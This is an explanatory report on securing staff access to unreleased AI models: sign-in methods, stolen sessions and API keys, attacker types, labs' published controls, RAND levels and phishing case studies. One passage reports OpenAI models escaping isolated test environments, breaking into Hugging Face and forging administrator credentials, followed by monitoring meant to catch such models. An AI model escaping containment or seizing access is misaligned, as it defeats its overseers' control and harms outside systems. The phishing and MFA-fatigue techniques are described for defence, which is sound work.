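# Controlling employee access to unreleased AI models: single sign-on, hardware keys, device checks and per-request authorization

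## Internal model gateways and the attacks they face

Staff at an AI lab use its newest models every day, often long before anyone outside can buy them. They reach these models through an internal chat page or a programming interface (API), a web address where a program sends prompts and gets answers. Both send the prompt to an inference gateway, the service that receives every prompt sent to a model, checks whether it is allowed, and, if so, passes it to the machines that run the model. Anyone who can sign in as an employee can therefore use whatever that employee can use, including unreleased models, which are available to a lab's staff or selected outsiders but not to the general public.

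Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an exploratory model called Model 2 that it does not plan to release, but its staff use it "heavily" for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation group Apollo Research, uses the term "privileged access" for permission to use a system before its external release. It lists ways a lab might ration this access, such as by team or seniority, but too little was public to tell what labs actually do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from the many internally used models that are also available to the public, because the capabilities of the newest models, and the harm a thief could do with them, are especially hard to assess.

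### One prompt from a browser

Labs publish little about their own model gateways, so the description of them here is partly inferred. Google and the US standards agency NIST have documented the usual design for controlling access to a large company's internal web applications, and a model gateway fits at the end of the request path in that design.

When an employee opens the chat page and her browser holds no proof of an earlier sign-in, the page sends her to the identity provider, the service that checks who a user is and confirms it to other applications. With this arrangement, called single sign-on (SSO), one login gives her access to the chat page, her mail, the code repository and anything else the company has connected. The company has only one login page to defend and one account to disable when she leaves, but an attacker who gets past that page can also reach everything connected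 to it.

If a company requires only a password, anyone who steals an employee's password can log in from anywhere.

Most companies require more than a password. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds of proof to sign in. NIST's *Glossary* lists three kinds, which are something you know, something you have and something you are, so two passwords would not qualify. An employee's second factor might be a short code from her phone, an approval prompt on it, or a hardware security key, a small device that signs login challenges when touched, using a private key that never leaves it. A thief can use a code only with her password and only for a short time, but a fake login page can collect both and use them immediately. If she uses approval prompts, a thief with her password can send them repeatedly until she accepts one, without taking her phone. If she uses a hardware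 key, the thief would have to take it from her and would still need her password or the key's PIN.

The identity provider now sends the chat page an assertion, a signed statement that she has logged in. An assertion normally expires within minutes and names the only application that may accept it, so a stolen copy is of little use to an attacker who doesn't act quickly.

The session token is a more valuable target. Once the chat page has accepted the assertion, it gives the employee's browser a token, usually a cookie, that shows she has already signed in, so she doesn't have to log in again at every click. NIST classes this token as a secret issued at authentication to keep the session continuous. An ordinary cookie is a bearer token, which isn't tied to her laptop and works for anyone who holds it. A thief who copies it into another browser can prompt the model as her, with no password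 or second factor, until the token expires or someone cancels it. The identity provider also sets its own cookie, which lets her open other applications through SSO without logging in again. A thief who has that cookie can start a new session in every application she is allowed to use.

The employee then types her prompt, and the browser sends it with the cookie to the chat page's server, which forwards the prompt and her name to the gateway. The server proves its own identity with the credential of a service account, which is an account used by a program instead of a person. If the gateway accepts the employee's name from the server without verifying it, anyone who extracts this credential can send prompts in any employee's name. The gateway checks whether she may use the model she picked, logs the request and passes the prompt to the inference machines. Their answer returns by the same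 route, sometimes through a filter that checks it for dangerous content. She never holds a credential that opens the model file itself.

Google's version adds a device check before the user signs in. In the walk-through in Thinkst's *Farseeing* (2017), the browser presents a certificate that identifies the laptop. Access then depends on both the person and the machine, so a stolen password typed on the thief's own computer fails at the device check.

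### The same prompt from a script

A researcher who wants to put ten thousand test questions to a model overnight writes a script. Nobody is there to touch a security key while it runs, so the script sends an API key instead, a long random string that the researcher created earlier on an internal page and saved in a file. The requests go straight to the gateway without passing through an identity provider or a second-factor check, and often there is no session that expires.

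An API key is usually a bearer token, like the cookie, but it tends to last much longer and be stored in more places, including code repositories, shared notebooks, log files and the laptop's disk. Whoever finds it can use it from their own machine until someone revokes it, unless the gateway also restricts where the key works. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to the subject, warns that software agents in general may face weaker authentication requirements than human users, such as an API key instead of MFA.

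An attacker who steals a browser session may also be able to gain script access, because the page that issues API keys normally sits behind SSO. An hour with the session may be enough to create a key that keeps working after the session ends. If the security team resets the victim's password and cancels her sessions but doesn't revoke her API keys, the attacker can still use that key.

### Zero trust

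Older corporate networks let employees reach internal applications because they were in the office or connected to it through a virtual private network (VPN). Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is considered screened. Under zero trust, being on the company network doesn't grant access, and the system checks the user and device for each resource.

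The Jericho Forum publicized the case against trusting network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". Google's programme, BeyondCorp, began after Operation Aurora, a sophisticated intrusion in 2009, according to *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a web page on the programme. Saltonstall (2017), in *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN*, dates the start to 2010 and explains that the old VPN gave a user access to either the whole network or none of it. The first paper, *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), appeared in December 2014 and announced that Google was removing the need for a privileged intranet and moving its corporate applications to the internet. Two years later, in another *BeyondCorp* paper, Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016) wrote that Google treated both its internal and external networks as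 completely untrusted.

Despite its name, per-request authorization may not involve a fresh check for every request. NIST defines zero trust in terms of "least privilege per-request access decisions", but a tenet in the same document grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". An attacker can use a stolen session token until the next check. Google has since become dissatisfied with the unit of access as well. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026) argue that checking identity and device for each application is too coarse once AI agents make the requests. In their example, an internal sales agent asks for a secret strategy document, and the BeyondCorp check lets the request through because the agent, user and machine all have valid credentials.

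### Five attackers

The credentials on these two routes suggest five kinds of attacker. Access controls protect against the first four to varying degrees, but do very little against the fifth.

**An outsider with a stolen password** is the easiest attacker to stop. The password may come from a fake login page, a breach of another website where the employee reused it, or a seller. In one of Valente and Zalewski's scenarios, an outside party buys a contractor's stolen credentials. Any second factor makes this attack harder, and one that a fake site cannot reuse stops it almost entirely.

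**An outsider with a stolen session** can bypass sign-in because the employee has already passed MFA. Malware can copy session cookies from the employee's browser. Relay phishing can also capture the session, using a fake login page that immediately passes what the victim types to the real site. A stronger sign-in method doesn't stop malware from copying a cookie afterward. Useful controls against stolen sessions include short token lifetimes, tokens that work only on the device to which the company issued them, and fresh checks during the session.

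**An outsider who controls an employee's laptop** also defeats most of those defenses. The requests come from the right machine, with the right certificate, and the attacker can wait for the employee to sign in. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes a new tier of safeguards, lists the compromise of employee devices first among six attack vectors and includes malware, credential phishing and hardware theft in that category. Device checks may reveal an infection, and requiring a physical touch at sensitive moments limits what the intruder can do alone. Neither is certain to work against a careful intruder who stays within the employee's normal habits.

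**A contractor who shares access** is a different problem because the account holder gives out the password or API key willingly. Hardware keys and company-managed laptops make sharing more awkward, since the contractor must hand over a physical device instead of text, but contractors often work on equipment that their own employer supplies. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group that gained unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the model was restricted to selected partners, included a third-party contractor for Anthropic.

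**An employee who misuses valid access** passes every check because she is who she claims to be, on her own laptop, using a model her job entitles her to use. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that, under zero trust in general, a malicious insider or a thief with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. The remaining defences are narrow permissions and people reading the logs, but the logs are incomplete. Anthropic's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees in August 2026, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's report. Leading developers have acknowledged that their present defences are insufficient against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a foreign intelligence service, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

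### Stolen use and stolen weights

Any of these people can get the model's answers through the gateway, but the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, stay on the inference machines. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model on outside hardware, where, as Anthropic points out, the lab's monitoring and safeguards no longer apply. The lab can cut off a hijacked login within minutes of learning about it, but it cannot take back a copied file.

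Weight theft and stolen use call for different defences. Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large, stealing them would take a long time and would probably show up in the traffic. Anthropic also requires a second person's approval before an employee gets access to weights. Neither measure does much to prevent stolen use, because a page of text is only a few kilobytes and no lab could require a colleague to approve every prompt.

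Stolen use is the lesser loss, but an outsider using a staff login may get a more dangerous model than any paying customer does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company's released models ship with classifiers, separate filters that check inputs and outputs in real time, while outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards. Some labs also keep "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without the usual refusals, and a login that can reach them is worth far more to a thief than an ordinary one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, asks whether they restrict these versions to staff with a research need and for a limited time.

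Internal routes to a model can lack its usual safeguards, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months up to April 2026, the company's blocking filters for biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. On the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, and for roughly two weeks they could reach models including Mythos Preview without those filters. They did not take any model weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks, so the delay in detection mattered more than the speed of revocation.

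Using a model can also become a way to steal it. Answers collected in bulk can help train an imitation of the model. An internal model that works as an agent may be able to read code or run commands with its user's permissions, and a thief who gets into that user's session could use it to do the same. Anthropic counts the widening of limited access among the ways an attacker could reach its weights.

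Anthropic's 2025 standards do not clearly cover the use of an unreleased model through stolen access. The security standard concerns whether attackers could steal the weights. The deployment standard covers misuse, but its red-teaming test applies to "generally accessible systems", which excludes unreleased models. The nearest provision covers trusted users who receive a version with reduced safeguards, and its suggested controls include vetting, secure access controls, monitoring and log retention.

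## What AI labs have disclosed about their access controls

Most of what AI labs have published about staff access concerns model weights or the research systems used to train and test models. They have published very little about the gateway through which staff prompt unreleased models, and a control announced for weights may not apply to that gateway.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's May 2025 report on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) contains an unusually full list of access controls. ASL-3 is the tier of safeguards the company adopted as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. The sign-in controls are multi-factor authentication with hardware keys, single sign-on, session timeouts, permissions based on an employee's role, and "context-aware access controls". Anthropic doesn't define the last term, but in the security industry it usually means that access depends on circumstances such as the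 user's device and location. The device controls are managed laptops, health monitoring, device authorization, software that looks for signs of an attack, and allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only programs the company has approved. Anthropic claims only that the allowlist and the detection software together block "less sophisticated malware".

The company describes the sign-in controls as protection for "model weights and critical systems" but doesn't say whether its internal chat page is a critical system. Hardware keys probably protect that page anyway, if it uses the same SSO login. Session timeouts are harder to infer because a company can set different timeouts for different applications.

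Anthropic requires a second person to approve an employee's access to model weights. The employee must also sign in with a hardware key and justify the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic does not say that it uses this procedure for ordinary chat.

The ASL-3 security standard also defines which attackers the controls should stop. It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime groups, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. Anthropic excluded these groups because it believed Claude Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase the harm they could do, and it expected further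 testing to confirm this. That reasoning may not hold for the much stronger models its staff use now.

Anthropic's promise of robust controls against "internal employees" also covers only "basic" insiders, who have neither persistent nor temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic classes anyone who has such access, or can request it, as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of hacking skill, and excludes them from the promise. A researcher who only chats with a model is presumably a basic insider.

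In 2026 Anthropic began issuing Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. It said the first, in February, covered security controls as well as the models themselves. The August edition has an appendix on weight security, according to rud.is. In the same edition, Anthropic reports that staff use Model 2 heavily but that it doesn't expect to deploy Model 1 widely even inside the company, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 1's limited deployment could reflect a restriction on access or low demand, since the model is broadly similar to ones staff already have.

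Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on redactions, and the company omits some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current protections. All full-time employees receive the unredacted version. If they read it behind the ordinary staff login, anyone who stole one employee's session could read it too.

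### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) gives a fairly detailed account of the supercomputers on which the company trained its models, but it deals with research systems and is now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI kept staff identities in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, which can require further verification when a new session looks risky and can flag unusual logins. An internal service called AccessManager managed permissions and sent each access request to the approvers named in the resource's policy. Access to storage holding model weights required approval from several people, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless renewed. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest narrower roles, so that staff would rely less on broad ones.

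A service like AccessManager could also control who may prompt an unreleased model, but OpenAI did not mention internal chat. The system OpenAI described in 2024 was built on Microsoft's cloud. The infrastructure has probably changed since then. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* refers to protecting weights, customer data and critical systems "across multiple cloud environments".

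A 2025 OpenAI statement for partner governments in its OpenAI for Countries programme comes closer to covering model use. OpenAI said that its protections for every model deployment include "hardware-backed security, zero-trust architecture, and strong cryptographic safeguards". It also promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its information systems, intellectual property and models. Access to "models" could easily include chat use, but the statement is a short set of assurances, and "hardware-backed" could refer to employees' security keys, chips in their laptops or equipment in a data centre. The FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key* mainly concerns a hardware passkey rule for outside users. It also reports that OpenAI staff use YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, but doesn't establish that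 every staff login requires one.

OpenAI tightened access again in August 2026, mainly to contain its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, models running with reduced safeguards had escaped from isolated test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had also forged administrator credentials for an internal software service and gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had critical hacking abilities, and that it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

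OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", the permissions an account holds permanently instead of on request. Reducing them limits what a thief can do with a stolen account. But OpenAI announced the change alongside stronger isolation for research workloads, and it didn't say whose privileges it had cut or by how much. A week later it added that it was "further controlling access to model weights", again without details.

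One of OpenAI's August changes requires monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra with tools, in addition to monitoring during training and evaluations. Automated detectors look for activity such as data theft and unauthorized access, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. OpenAI built this to catch a misbehaving model, but it might also catch an intruder who directs Astra to steal data. The requirement would not cover an intruder who only asks Astra questions, without tools.

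### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about staff access to models at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Google DeepMind's staff may well reach unreleased Gemini models through BeyondCorp, but that is an inference. Google's Beyond Zero proposal would extend BeyondCorp to AI agents. Meta and xAI appear to have published no comparable account of how their staff sign in.

### RAND's security levels

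The best-known outside yardstick comes from the research organization RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it and should stop a more capable class of attacker. RAND intends them as benchmarks that help a lab find gaps, not as a standard for certification. These are the main requirements that bear on staff access:

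| Level | Attackers it should stop | Sign-in | Devices | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | MFA, usually a password plus a text message or authentication app; SSO | Screen lock after a short idle period, such as 60 seconds | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Hardware security key or similar for sensitive actions, with a new check after a short period, such as 60 seconds | Security updates within, for example, 7 days, or no access | Relevant staff only; weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
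| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Authentication for every wired and wireless network connection | Required security software and encryption before a device can join the network | No persistent access; caps on the number of people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Random passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of entropy | Automatic verification before network access; stripped-down systems such as Chromebooks | Only through specialized hardware |
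| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No recovery route for lost keys that protect weights | Frequent physical inspection inside the isolated network | Isolated network or tamper-resistant hardware; nobody works alone |

The SL3 caps depend on what a person can do with the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits data output. Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some thought weights could not be secure unless a lab restricted access to the low tens of people, while others considered this unnecessary or infeasible.

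RAND applies its strictest sign-in rules to "sensitive interactions", which at SL2 are direct access to weights, access to code that can reach them, and changes that affect the system's security. Prompting a model isn't on that list, and at SL3 RAND distinguishes access to weights from "using them for inference". A lab could therefore meet the SL2 rule on hardware keys while its staff opened the internal chat page with a password and a text-message code. RAND also excludes misuse of legitimate APIs from its study, and acknowledges that even the tamper-resistant hardware it proposes for SL5 would not prevent it.

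RAND recommends two SL3 measures that apply to a gateway. The first limits the number of inferences per second from the same credentials, which would slow down a thief trying to collect answers in bulk. The second, for sufficiently capable models, rules out any separate API that bypasses the usual limits or monitoring. Internal routes need this rule because they may carry unfiltered traffic, as Anthropic's human feedback platforms do.

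Anthropic has disclosed that it uses hardware keys, which match part of SL2, and temporary, two-party access to weights, which matches part of SL3. OpenAI's expiring permissions and approval by several people also match part of SL3. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent in May 2025, a figure that included "security-adjacent" roles. Neither lab has said how many people can reach its weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether either meets all of SL3.

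RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind AI models and states that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. That estimate is based on how closely the measures follow common industry practice, not on an audit. A separate effort, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that a lab must plan years ahead, so it has less bearing on everyday staff logins.

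### The EU's Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

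In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to keeping intruders off their networks with "multi-factor authentication, strong password enforcement, strong access management tools", a zero trust architecture, and restrictions on sharing devices and accounts. The chapter doesn't specify hardware keys or any other phishing-resistant method, so a text-message code would satisfy it. This makes its wording on authentication weaker than that of RAND's SL2.

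The Code's device requirements mostly concern where weights are stored. Signatories must keep a registry of every device and location that holds weights, and set up alerts that detect anyone copying unreleased weights to an unmanaged device. They must also install tools that detect attacks "on all networks and devices". The chapter does not separately require a check of the employee's laptop at sign-in, though a zero trust design would normally include one.

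For internal access, signatories commit to "explicitly authorising only required software and persons for access to model parameters". They must enforce this restriction with multi-factor authentication and check it at least every six months. Employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased parameters must also pass background checks.

It is unclear whether the rule on authorized persons covers someone who only prompts an unreleased model. "Access to model parameters" most naturally means reading or changing the weights, which a chat user can't do. But the rule appears under the heading "interface-access", and the same passage limits how many people may have "non-hardened" interface access. That implies that using a hardened interface is also interface access, and a gateway that returns only text could be a hardened interface. If the rule does cover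 prompting, a lab would have to authorize each person who can prompt an unreleased model and review the list twice a year. If it doesn't, only the general network measures protect the gateway.

### What no lab has published

No lab appears to have published the share of its staff who can prompt its unreleased models. The closest figure, which The Next Web reported for Anthropic's human feedback platforms, covers contractors rather than staff. Without a figure for staff, outsiders can't estimate how many employee logins would, if stolen, give access to a lab's newest model, or tell whether the lab has tried to reduce that number.

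Anthropic and OpenAI also have not disclosed how long sessions last. Anthropic enforces timeouts and OpenAI described risk checks when a session begins, but based on what they have written, a stolen cookie might work for fifteen minutes or several weeks.

Both companies have acknowledged making exceptions to their controls. In 2025 Anthropic's plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", and in 2024 OpenAI wrote that exceptions, with other safeguards to compensate, are sometimes vital to research. Neither said how many exceptions it had made. This may be the most important omission for assessing the risk from stolen logins, because an attacker needs only one account exempt from the hardware key requirement.

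Several other facts that an auditor would want also appear to be unpublished:

- whether every staff login to the chat page requires a hardware key, and what an employee can use instead if she loses hers
- whether a personal phone or laptop can open the chat page
- how long internal API keys last, and whether they work from any machine
- how often the gateway checks again that a user may still use a model
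- how many staff accounts attackers have taken over, and how long the lab took to notice

Labs have a reasonable argument for keeping some details of their access controls private. For instance, a thief who knew the exact session length would know how quickly to act. The argument is much weaker for totals, such as the percentage of staff with access or the number of exceptions in force at the end of a quarter, because these would do little to help an attacker choose a target.

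## Sign-in methods that resist repeated prompts and fake login pages

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that every staff login requires a hardware key, so the strength of other MFA methods matters. An outsider can defeat several of them remotely, without having the employee's phone.

Sign-in methods differ mostly in how well they resist two attacks. In relay phishing, an attacker uses a fake login page to capture an employee's code and enter it on the real site before it expires, even if it lasts only 30 seconds. In MFA fatigue, an attacker sends an employee repeated approval prompts until she accepts one.

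The table compares six common methods. It assumes that the attacker already knows the employee's password and that her account accepts no weaker method.

| Method | What the attacker still needs | Does MFA fatigue obtain it? | Does relay phishing obtain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | The current code, or control of her phone number | No | Yes |
| App code | The current code, or the secret that generates it | No | Yes |
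| Push approval | One tap on "approve" | Yes | Yes |
| Push with number matching | Her entry, on her phone, of the number on the attacker's login screen | Rarely, unless the attacker also contacts her | Yes |
| Synchronized passkey | Her unlocked device, or a copy of the private key | No | No |
| Hardware key | The key itself, and often its PIN | No | No |

### Codes from a text message or an app

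An attacker can steal text-message codes by taking over the employee's phone number. In a SIM swap, a mobile carrier moves the number to a SIM card that the attacker holds, often because the attacker has deceived or bribed someone at the carrier. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes how Lapsus$, a loosely organized extortion group, used this method against large companies. The group offered as much as $20,000 a week for carrier access that would let it carry out SIM swaps.

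Text-message codes also pass through other companies on their way to the phone. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* explains that Okta, an identity provider, used two companies to deliver these codes. One was Twilio, which sends texts and calls for other businesses. After attackers broke into Twilio in 2022 and accessed data relevant to Okta, Okta sent its messages through the other company instead.

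An authenticator app computes a new code, typically every 30 seconds, from the current time and a secret it shares with the identity provider. The code isn't sent over the phone network, so a SIM swap doesn't reveal it. But the identity provider has to keep a copy of every employee's secret, and a thief who stole those copies could generate everyone's codes.

Guessing a code is rarely worthwhile for an attacker, and it is much easier to get the employee to type the code into a fake page. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the US government's current sign-in guidelines (SP 800-63B-4), allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts before the identity provider must disable the method. With a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 0.01% chance of success.

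NIST classes codes sent by text or voice call as "restricted", the only methods with that status. An organization that uses them must offer an alternative, warn its users of the risks and have a plan for moving away from them. App codes aren't restricted, but NIST doesn't consider them phishing-resistant, because a typed code isn't tied to a particular login. A lab that replaces text messages with app codes therefore protects its codes from SIM swaps but remains just as exposed to relay phishing.

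### Push approval and the Uber breach

With push approval, the employee taps "approve" on her phone instead of copying a code. The prompt looks much the same whether she or an attacker started the login.

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes how an attacker got into the account of a contractor for the ride-hailing company in September 2022. Malware on the contractor's personal device had exposed their Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web. The attacker tried to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. This kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted a request.

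The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts and gained higher permissions on tools including G-Suite and Slack. Uber doesn't explain how one contractor's account led to the others. The attacker posted a message to a company-wide Slack channel, made some internal sites display a graphic image, downloaded some Slack messages, and accessed or downloaded information from an invoice-management tool. Uber was still investigating when it published this description four days after disclosing the incident, but it had found no sign that the attacker had accessed the systems behind its public apps or its databases of sensitive user information.

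A single approval could be even more damaging at an AI lab. If the contractor's role included access to an unreleased model, the attacker could start prompting it immediately, without taking over other accounts.

Repeated prompts are dangerous even when each one is unlikely to work. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee has a 1% chance of approving any unwanted prompt, independently of the others. An attacker would succeed about 5% of the time with five prompts, 39% with 50 (1 − 0.99^50), and 63% with 100. NIST recommends a reasonable limit on prompts since the last successful login but doesn't specify a number.

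Limiting prompts per account helps less if the attacker has passwords for many accounts. Under the same assumptions, sending one prompt to each of 50 employees also succeeds about 39% of the time, and each employee sees only one odd request. A security team would have to look across accounts to find the pattern.

Real prompts are not independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower. An employee who has refused 20 prompts may realize that someone has her password and report it, or she may give in because she wants to sleep. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers sometimes sent prompts late at night. In a few cases they also posed as help desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve the prompts.

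### Number matching

Number matching prevents an employee from approving a login with a careless tap. The login screen shows a number, which she has to type into the app on her phone. During an MFA fatigue attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where she can't see it.

NIST now requires a step of this kind for push approval. It no longer accepts designs in which the user only confirms that the numbers on two screens match, because users may approve without comparing them. It also rejects designs in which the user picks the right number from a short list. In the illustration above, if the employee chose at random from three numbers whenever she gave in, an attacker sending 50 prompts would still get in about 15% of the time. NIST requires at least six digits, but some commercial apps use fewer.

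An attacker can still get around number matching by phoning the employee as "IT support", reading out the number and asking her to enter it. The attacker can also use a fake login page. He starts a login at the real site and copies the number onto the fake page, and the employee enters it because she believes she is logging in. Number matching is a useful improvement for a lab that already uses push approval, but it doesn't replace a phishing-resistant method.

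### The Lapsus$ review

Uber believed its attacker was affiliated with Lapsus$, which had eight to ten known members as of April 2022, some of them teenagers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, studied Lapsus$ and other groups that used similar methods. It consulted nearly 40 organizations and individuals and about 130 public sources.

The Board concluded that widely used forms of MFA were not sufficient for most organizations or consumers. It especially criticized text messages and voice calls, and urged organizations to move to phishing-resistant methods that comply with FIDO2, the set of open standards behind passkeys and modern hardware keys. It also found that attackers often bought working credentials from "initial access brokers", criminals who specialize in breaking in and selling the access. Some groups paid employees and contractors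 directly to hand over credentials or approve MFA requests.

Bribery is an underrated reason to avoid push approval. An employee who takes a bribe can approve the attacker's prompt from home and later claim she tapped it by accident. With a hardware key, she would have to give the key away, touch it herself at the attacker's request or let the attacker control her computer, all of which are harder to explain as a mistake.

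The Board also reported that organizations were "especially resilient" if they used application or token-based MFA, or had strong intrusion detection. This is weak evidence for any particular method. The MFA category covers several kinds of app and physical token, companies that buy better MFA probably have better security in general, and some known victims declined to take part in the review.

### Twilio and Cloudflare

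A better comparison is a phishing campaign in the summer of 2022 that hit more than 130 organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Twilio Says Employees Targeted in Separate Smishing, Vishing Attacks*. Two of the targets, Twilio and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published detailed accounts.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says that in mid-July, attackers posing as IT staff sent current and former employees hundreds of text messages with links to fake Okta login pages, at addresses such as twilio-sso.com. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools. The attackers were active until 9 August, five days after Twilio learned of the intrusion.

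The breach affected 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. The attackers also added devices to the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's authenticator app. An added device could generate the user's codes, so an app that shares its secrets between devices gives attackers another way to steal those codes.

Twilio had also suffered a smaller breach on 29 June, when attackers, probably the same ones, talked an employee into giving up credentials over the phone. After the second incident, Twilio gave all employees FIDO2 hardware tokens. It did not say which second factor it had used before, but researchers who studied the wider campaign found that the attackers' fake pages collected both passwords and one-time codes.

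Cloudflare (2022) describes very similar messages. On 20 July, at least 76 of its employees received texts within a minute, on personal and work phones. The texts linked to cloudflare-okta.com, which the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. The page copied Okta's login screen and sent whatever the victim typed to the attacker over Telegram. It then asked for a code from the victim's authenticator app, which the attacker could have used at the real site before it expired.

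Three employees entered their usernames and passwords on the fake page. According to Cloudflare's logs, the attacker then tried to log in with the correct passwords and failed, because Cloudflare required a hardware key for every application and didn't use app codes. The fake page was also designed to download remote-control software after collecting an app code. None of the three employees reached that stage, and Cloudflare says its device security software would have blocked the installation.

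Cloudflare employees began reporting the texts almost immediately, and within about two minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices blocked the fake domain. But the team didn't reset the three stolen passwords until 23:37, 47 minutes after the messages began. An attacker needs only seconds to relay a code, so if Cloudflare had relied on codes, even this response would probably have been too slow.

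The attack on Cloudflare is strong evidence for hardware keys. The attackers tried to log in with working passwords, and the logs show that they failed because Cloudflare also required a key. The breach at Twilio makes it less plausible that the attackers were simply incompetent.

The attacks on Twilio and Cloudflare were still not a controlled experiment, since the companies differed in more than their sign-in methods, including how quickly staff reported the messages. Twilio hasn't published how many employees entered credentials or which second factor they used, so it isn't possible to compare success rates. The attack tested the hardware keys of only three Cloudflare employees. Cloudflare also sells some of the security products it credits in its account of the attack, though the hardware keys come from other vendors.

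### How a WebAuthn login works

Hardware keys stopped the relay at Cloudflare because they use WebAuthn, the web standard that browsers use for both hardware keys and passkeys. When an employee registers her hardware key, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for the identity provider's domain, such as login.lab.example. The private key stays in the device. The identity provider stores the public key, which can check signatures but can't create them, so a thief who copies the provider's database can't use it to log in.

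A later login has four steps:

1. The identity provider sends the browser a challenge, a fresh random value. NIST requires at least 64 bits, which makes it practically impossible to reuse an old response.
2. The browser identifies the site. It records the address of the page that requested the login and checks that the page may use credentials for the domain it has named.
3. The hardware key finds the private key for that domain. After the employee touches the device and, if required, enters her PIN, it produces a signature that covers the domain, the challenge and the page's address.
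4. The identity provider verifies the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own, and that the employee touched the device.

A relay attack fails at the second or third step. The attacker opens the real login page, receives a genuine challenge and passes it to a fake page at lab-login.example. If the fake page requests a signature for login.lab.example, the browser refuses because the page belongs to another domain. If the page requests a signature for its own domain, the hardware key has no matching credential. Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the signed data would contain the fake page's address, and the identity provider would reject it at the fourth step.

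The employee doesn't need to notice that a login page is fake. She has no code to type into it, and her browser won't request a signature the attacker could use. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires that the protection not depend on the user's vigilance.

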